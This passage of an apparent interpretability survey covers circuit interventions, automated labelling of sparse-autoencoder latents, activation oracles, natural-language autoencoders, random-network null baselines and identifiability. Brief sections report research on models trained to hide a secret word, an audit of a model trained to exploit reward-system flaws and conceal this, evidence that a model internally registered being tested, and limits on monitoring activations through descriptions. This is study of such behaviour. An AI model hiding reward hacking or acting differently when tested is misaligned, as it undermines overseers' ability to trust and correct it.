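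Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the remaining steps. When a score is mediocre, revising the algorithm in this way is more useful than making the map more flexible, which could raise the score and hide the missing variable. The revision was easier here than it would usually be, because the researchers knew the formula and could recognise what the groups had in common. They also applied the method to factual recall and to tasks in which a model must remember which items belong together.

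### Circular representations and ordinary addition

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it calculates with them by ordinary addition and then converts the sum to a month. Their evidence shows how interventions can test which algorithm a model uses when competing hypotheses make different predictions.

They first used DAS to find where the calculation happens. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately, with an IIA above 95%. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the result became available instead. Probes could not reliably find the circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two numbers.

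They then patched between tasks. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". In the reverse direction, patching from questions about months into addition prompts produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were too high by exactly 100) and never produced a month. The model therefore represented 9 and 21 months differently, although both correspond to September and would look the same under circular arithmetic. Even when the model had answered a question about months wrongly, the patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

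Only 28 of the layer's neurons performed most of this computation. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. The neurons do use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than periods of 12 for months or 7 for days of the week.

The least secure step is an experiment in which the researchers changed the answers by moving activations along these decimal circles. They had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, which may well have taken the activations outside their usual range. The patches between tasks have less of this weakness because they transfer values from real prompts.

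Engels and colleagues had earlier changed a model's answers by moving activations around the circle of weekdays. This was good evidence that the circle carries information about the weekday to later layers, but it could not show that the model calculates by rotation. A model that reads the weekday from the circle, converts it to a number and adds would respond in the same way.

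## Putting a feature into words

An intervention can show that a latent or direction affects the output, but someone still has to say what it represents. In language models, people usually start from the texts that activate it most strongly. A person or another language model looks for what these texts have in common and writes a label, such as "song titles". (With image networks, synthetic images can replace the examples.)

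### How a latent gets its label

Some autoencoders have millions of latents, so language models now write most of the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

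Researchers then test the label on new text. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in its 2023 neuron-description project, a language model uses only the label to predict how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Detection is a simpler test in which the model predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in an excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and the use of open models made scoring about 150 times cheaper.

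*SAEBench* uses a form of detection with 14 excerpts per latent. Two have the highest activations, two are sampled in a way that favours high activations, and ten are random. Most latents are inactive on most text, so a judge that always answered "no" would usually score about 71% (ten out of 14). A score of 80% is only about nine points above that.

Labelling a latent from its top examples assumes that its strongest activations are typical of the rest, that the texts cover everything it responds to, that it has one short meaning, and that the labeller has words for that meaning.

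Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on passages about bitcoin and 4 on passages about any other currency. A sample contains 20 passages about bitcoin and 80 about other currencies. Someone who reads the ten strongest examples sees only bitcoin and labels the latent "bitcoin". The label gets a perfect score when tested on the other ten bitcoin passages and ten passages that don't activate the latent. But on all 100 activating passages and 100 inactive ones, it gets only 120 of 200 right, because it misses the 80 passages about other currencies. Simulation, in which a judge uses the label to predict activations, hides much of this failure. If the judge predicts 10 for bitcoin and 0 for everything else, the correlation with the true activations is still 0.79, because the largest activations affect it most.

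Paulo and colleagues saw the same trade-off in real latents. Labels based only on the examples that activated a latent most strongly were concise and described those examples well, but missed much of the other input that activated it. Sampling from the whole range of activations gave broader labels, some of them too vague to be useful.

They also found that 15% of the latents in an autoencoder with 131,000 per layer never activated on their 10 million tokens. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, that share fell to 1%.

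Other latents can be described simply only by their effect on what the model writes. Activating one latent made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description. Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring for such latents. A language model reads text generated with the latent switched on, and the score measures how much this raises the probability it assigns to the label. If English has no short phrase for what a latent tracks, its label will still score low, which can be mistaken for a fault in the latent.

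### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) ran into the coverage problem before automated labelling became common. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who had used just one of these datasets would have had a convincing label that missed the patterns in the other two.

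Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in activation space. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

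Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotator error and partly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to be close to each other and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from one dataset to the next.

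Some directions seem to keep their meaning across datasets, but many don't. For 27% of the word–neuron pairs the study examined in the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. Only 7.4% showed a steady change in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The study used one activation per sentence, so it doesn't show how often the illusion affects labels based on individual tokens.

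Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. Since then, researchers have largely moved from neurons to autoencoder latents and have begun scoring labels on new text. These scores can also depend on the dataset. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the texts, the random choice of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. Together, these choices affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did, for all four scoring methods and both models they tested. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

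Average scores were fairly stable even though the scores of individual latents changed a lot. With most scoring methods, the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Using more examples per latent should reduce this noise, but it would not remove the dependence on the dataset. Some of that dependence may be real, since Wikipedia contains little text that would activate a latent for computer code.

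*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes scoring a latent without labelling it, by testing whether a reader can spot an excerpt that doesn't activate it among others that do. The labeller's vocabulary then no longer affects the score, but random directions in BERT might well pass this test too, because the sentences that activated them most strongly had something in common. Researchers also score latents from networks with random weights for comparison.

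### Language models that describe activations

A label summarises what a latent does across many texts. Newer tools describe a single activation, or a short run of them, in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one, after the second layer, the oracle's own activation h becomes

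h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the activation under study, rescaled here to the length of h. The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a hidden instruction, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activation. The text or the instruction always supplied the correct answer.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt, and the oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. They named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles did at least as well as every other method, including prompting the model. They also often gave wrong answers without any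 sign of uncertainty.

Training natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) doesn't require questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation h, and the reconstructor turns that description into an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has the same role as the latents in a sparse autoencoder.

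This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise texts by listing the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next, and first trained both copies on these summaries. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the summaries. The descriptions therefore start from another model's guess about what activations contain, and the team accepts that this introduces "unknown biases". The share of variance explained rose from 30–40% after training on the summaries to 60–80% after full training.

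Some NLA findings have since been confirmed independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

In another test, the description of an activation at the end of a couplet's first line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses, although the word "mouse" in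 the edited descriptions may have directly made the model more likely to write it.

### The activation or the describing model

The describing model has knowledge of its own, so it can give a correct answer that it didn't get from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two earlier tools, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT is similar to activation oracles in that it trains a model to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained for the task.

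On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT was right 64% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. The same model scored 64% when it received the original text instead of activations, so these questions can't show that a tool extracts anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based only on the reconstructed text matched LIT's accuracy on most tasks.

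They then invented people with a home country, favourite food and other details, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the details fitted stereotypes about the person's name, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details between people. After the shuffle, LIT's and Patchscopes' answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. With made-up countries, foods and other details, both tools scored zero.

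For the reverse test, Li and colleagues taught the describing model about imaginary people the target model had never encountered. The tools still gave the correct details 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the details could not have come from the target's activations.

The zero scores are harder to interpret, because a model that has just read a name may not represent that person's favourite food at all. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy on open-weight models rose from about 5% without training to 14% with it. The gain is small, but the shuffled details can't be inferred from a name, so some of the gain probably came from the activations. They also found that the target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people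 but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge may not have been firmly represented in the activations.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave an oracle activations from identical phrases, taken while the model worked either on a complete problem or on one that lacked necessary information. The oracle gave the same answer about missing information in 53 of 54 cases. When they asked about topics that Chinese models censor, an oracle without activations sometimes revealed more than one that received them. Training had apparently loosened the oracle's own censorship.

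In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that some poor results come from how researchers score the answers. The oracles based on Qwen tend to say "no" whatever the question. On a task about detecting flattery of the user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but it gave "yes" a higher probability for a positive case than for a negative one 83% of the time. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues used the same ranking measure on their own flattery task and got 60% at best.

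Models trained to hide a secret word provide a better test of whether a tool merely recovers the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models fine-tuned to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, and the same text gave different answers depending on the hidden word, which the text alone can't explain. However, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic strongly biases a model's activations towards it, so these secrets may be easier to read than those of an ordinary model.

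*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) added and subtracted activations, as in word analogies. The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. This is further evidence that NLAs respond to the activation itself, since no single text had produced these combinations.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period when a book was written. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. This suggests that the model represents things it doesn't report when asked. But the verbaliser began as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so it could have recovered parts of the text and made the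 inference itself.

The same uncertainty affects one of the best results for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to hide that it did so. Without access to the training data, automated auditors could find the cause with an NLA, but not reliably with a sparse autoencoder. The team had initialised the NLA from the audited model, so the knowledge could have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation. The difference may not matter to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model represented at that moment.

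### Good reconstruction and false descriptions

A description can depend on the activation and still be false. Suppose a natural language autoencoder swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description and its reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions stay the same, but every description that mentions either animal is now wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling of this kind. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a related philosophical argument that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without being correct about what the activation does.

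The penalty that keeps descriptions close to ordinary English makes a complete swap unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the NLAs they tested don't seem to rely on a private code. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and the rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

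Denamganaï tested whether language model judges can tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two claims. On the scoring scale, 0% is the result for a judge given mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. A judge that read NLA descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, while one that read the conversation scored 92% to 100%. Judges that read the descriptions were much better at matching an account to its conversation.

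Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded true statements about the text. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. But the judge could check only claims about the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's internal workings.

Such claims are the main reason to use an NLA, and they are much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. These appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, seven of which had no written mention of testing, and in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. The rate on the tests fell or stayed the same when the prompts were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions track a real difference between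 tests and ordinary use, but point out that the underlying state might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

In another experiment, Denamganaï tested whether a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused the model's answer by removing the hint and seeing whether the answer changed. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, so someone who relied on them could wrongly conclude that it had not affected the answer.

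## Running the method on a random network

A linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a language model that writes labels will produce a result for almost any network. An analyst can test how much of that result depends on what the network learned by running the same method on a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. This is usually a network with the same architecture and random weights. It has learned nothing, so whatever the method finds must come from the method, the architecture or the data. Saliency maps and alignment maps have both produced convincing results on such networks.

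### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides space. The difference was significant at p < 0.001 in 16 voxels, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

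With 8,064 tests at that threshold, about eight false positives would be normal. Standard corrections for the number of tests removed all 16, even at a much looser threshold of p = 0.25.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, as it did for the salmon. But a linear probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

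The random network's activations contain information about sentiment because different words produce different activations. Suppose the network turns "great" into (2, 1) and "awful" into (−1, 2). A probe with weights (3, −1) gives 5 for the first and −5 for the second, so it separates them. The probe learned from the labels which word is positive, so the network only had to give the two words different activations.

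### A test against many random networks

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Run the method on the real network and record the result, T_obs.
3. Make B randomised versions of the network, run the whole method on each, and record T each time.
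4. Count how many of these B values are at least as high as T_obs, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If the real network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), so this is the smallest possible p-value. With B = 20 it is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two of the 20 random networks scored at least as well as the real one, p would be 3/21, or 0.14.

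Twenty random networks are enough for one comparison but not for many. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. An analyst who tests 12 layers therefore needs a p-value below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment. Averaging over a sentence keeps much of the information about which words it contains, and those words may predict a review's sentiment quite well even when the network is untrained. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, though it did not reach significance.

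For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers also contain this information, but mostly because the part of speech can be predicted from the word itself.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the blocks after them had random weights. The word vectors alone gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while trained blocks raised it slightly. The difference was clearly significant by the final layers, so training the blocks had added something, but most of what the probe could read was already in the word vectors.

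### Labels for the latents of random transformers

Automated label scores have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each:

- one with all weights random, but with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
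- one with the trained word vectors and everything else random;
- the model as it was before its first training step.

As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each autoencoder and to score the labels by fuzzing (the test with marked tokens).

For the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the test became less informative as the models grew.

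The trained and random models had different kinds of latents. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Many of the random models' latents responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "tasks", which makes them easy to label. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

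The labels could hide this difference. In one random model, the examples that activated one latent most strongly all contained the token "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" or "Starkville". The labelling model described the latent as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only the label might think the random network had an abstract concept of authority.

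A short calculation shows why autoencoders can work on random networks at all. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active. A random layer that multiplies this by a matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The dictionary changes from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is still a sum of a few vectors. Real layers also have nonlinearities, which may even add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders needed less latent activity to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the original vectors equally well. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

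### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent stay random. The thresholds and the dictionary vectors are still learned.
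- In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

In the headline results, the restricted autoencoders score about the same as the fully trained ones, which should score much higher if high scores meant that an autoencoder had found meaningful features. On interpretability, measured here as the accuracy of the latents' labels in a detection test, the restricted versions score 0.87 and the fully trained versions 0.90. On sparse probing, which predicts a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single best latent, the scores are 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, which tries to change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there, they are 0.73 and 0.72.

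These scores come from different restricted versions. The table shows the results for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matched the fully trained one on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, across two designs and three layers from two models. The fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three runs per version, so the other differences could be real but too small to detect. Saying that the restricted versions "match" fully trained ones is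 therefore an overstatement, although the gaps are small for autoencoders so severely restricted.

Some of the causal editing comparisons are weak evidence either way. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In the later Gemma layer and the Llama layer, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

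The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, which satisfies the constraint, and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, and conclude that the good scores must come from combining nearly random vectors. But a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature, and the encoder can learn freely. Their stricter versions are more convincing. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 with f, causal editing still scored 0.68 and sparse probing 0.64.

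The frozen encoder is the cleanest null baseline for labels and sparse probing, because both depend on which inputs activate a latent. Training did improve results on both. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. On sparse probing, the frozen encoder still achieved more than half of the trained version's gain over guessing, which scores 0.5. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

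One can correct for this by subtracting the score of a random autoencoder of the same size. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, where they match the latents of image models to human-labelled concepts. They also test the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. Of the measures they compared, only their own two reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They designed these two with such checks in mind, so a test by other researchers would be useful.

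Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of autoencoders in general. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing that transformers learned in training. Both positions seem right, because similar scores don't show that two autoencoders have equally good latents.

### When the null does as well

When a method scores the same on a trained network and a random one, the method may be producing the structure itself, the structure may already have been in the input, or the test may be too easy. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, 2026) gives the clearest example of a test that is too easy. It looked for physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave, in the activations of networks that solve physics equations. Such a network takes a position and a time, and training adjusts its weights until its output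 satisfies the equation. The study computed the quantities from independent solutions and compared each trained network with 20 null networks, five untrained and 15 trained on other equations.

Latents beat the 95th percentile of the null networks for 13 of 25 quantities, and linear probes did so for 16. Chance would produce one or two. Some margins were large. For the Burgers equation, in which a shock forms, probes recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, against 0.07 at the null's 95th percentile. The team then registered five predictions before training networks on three new equations, and all five held.

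On the heat equation, however, none of the three quantities beat the null when the team used latents, even though the trained networks solved the equation with an error of only 0.1%. The solution is a smooth bump that flattens over time, and probes could recover it almost perfectly from any of the networks, trained or not. This result therefore doesn't show that the heat networks learned nothing from training.

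Language may be a similarly easy case. Many words are rare and have fairly specific meanings, so an autoencoder can find many features in a random network that keeps words apart. Heap and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of chess transcripts, in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the way many words are.

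Beating the null can also mean less than it seems to. One set of networks in Patil and colleagues' study failed to learn a fast-moving wave, with an error of 98%, yet their latents beat the null on all four quantities tested. Training had changed these networks, but it had not taught them the solution. (Patil and colleagues report that failed networks do lack the derivative structure of their equations, so the choice of quantity matters.)

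### Which null to use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null and asks researchers to report which one they used. The best choice depends on the claim being tested.

| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Some blocks random | Word vectors and the other blocks | Do the trained weights in those blocks contribute? |
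| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual units? |
| Labels shuffled | The network and its activations | Is the link between activations and labels stronger than chance? |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture and the first part of training | Did the result appear later in training? |

The experiment on places needed random blocks with trained word vectors, because the claim was about what the model computes beyond its word vectors. If the researchers had randomised everything, the trained network's advantage over the random one would have included the contribution of its word vectors.

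A rotation might turn the activation (3, 0) into (2.1, 2.1). This would undermine a claim that the first unit alone tracks some property. A linear probe's score wouldn't change, because training can rotate its weights in the same way. Getting the same score before and after the rotation is therefore no reason to doubt a probe.

Shuffled labels are a weak null for most claims about learning. A sentiment probe on a randomly initialised BERT would beat this null, because the words in the input predict the labels. In Patil and colleagues' study, shuffling a quantity's values across positions and times destroyed its smoothness, and every quantity easily beat the shuffled null. Control tasks are stricter, because a probe can score well on them by memorising words.

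A network trained on different data can also serve as a null. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of people's brains, uses random-weight models to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout. It also compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on code to test whether the content of the training text matters. Because both kinds of model have been trained, a difference between them is easier to attribute to the text.

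Small details of the randomisation can affect the result. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models with random weights of the same scale as the trained weights resembled the trained models more closely than the untrained checkpoints did. A researcher who used only the untrained checkpoint would have found a larger difference from the trained model, part of which probably came from the size of the weights rather than what the model had learned.

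Randomising a network takes little computing power, but running the method again may take a lot. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders each took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU, so a test with B = 20 would take ten days for a single layer and setting. Probes need much less computing power, so there is little excuse for comparing a trained network only with guessing when using them.

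## When several explanations fit equally well

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that a result depends on training, but not that the reported explanation is the only one that fits the trained network. If others fit equally well, something other than the evidence determined which one the analyst saw.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An analyst looks for a circuit, a part of the network that can produce the behaviour by itself. To test a candidate, the analyst sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the output still equals X. The circuits "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all pass, so a search that tries A first and stops at the first pass reports "A only".

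The general argument runs as follows:

1. The evidence an analyst gathers leaves several allowed explanations with equally low error.
2. The method reports one of them.
3. The method's restrictions, penalties, search order or random seed determine which one.
4. Therefore, wherever the equally good explanations differ, the report reflects the method and not the network.

Statisticians call a question identifiable when the available evidence singles out one of the allowed answers. Here, this means that exactly one explanation in E, the set of allowed explanations, has the lowest average error. Explanations that differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the order in which an autoencoder lists its latents, count as the same.

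### Different factors behind the same data

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about methods that try to recover the separate factors behind a data set, such as the size and position of an object in a picture, without labels. If two or more independent factors produce the data, then infinitely many other sets of factors would produce exactly the same distribution of data, and each factor in those sets depends on all the original ones.

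For example, let z1 and z2 be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2

If z1 and z2 are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, then so are u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 − z2)/√2. Any picture computed from z1 and z2 can also be computed from u1 and u2, because z1 = (u1 + u2)/√2 and z2 = (u1 − u2)/√2. If z1 is size and z2 is position, u1 and u2 each mix the two, and we can't tell which pair is the real one from any number of pictures. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation like this would change, such as uniform ones.

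The team then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. Seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no way to identify the good models without labels.

The theorem allows any relation between factors and data, while most interpretability methods assume a more restricted one. An older result shows that the factors can be recovered if the data are linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that suitable assumptions about models and data may be enough in practice, and asks researchers to state them. An assumption can therefore make the answer to a question identifiable, but that answer is reliable only if the assumption holds.

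### Every explanation of a small network

The theorem concerns methods that use only data. Someone analyzing a network can also inspect its units and intervene on them, which should narrow the choice of explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

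In one study of a network trained on XOR, researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they listed every way to label its units as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, finding 535.8 on average and 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that responded to interventions as each algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

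Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search covered only part of the possibilities. The median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

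These totals overstate the disagreement. In another XOR network from the study, two of the listed explanations differ only in whether a unit computes the OR of its two inputs or copies the first. The first is the NAND of the network's two inputs (0 only when both are 1), and the second is their NOR (1 only when both are 0). Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is also 1, so the OR of the two always equals NAND, and both explanations give the unit the same output for every network input.

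Other labels do conflict. A unit in the first layer of the same network counts as NAND if the boundary between "0" and "1" is at an activation of −0.003, and as NOR if it is at 0.321. For the input (0, 1), NAND gives 1 and NOR gives 0. The unit apparently has three levels of activation, but the listed explanations allow only two, so the analyst has to merge the middle level with one of its neighbours.

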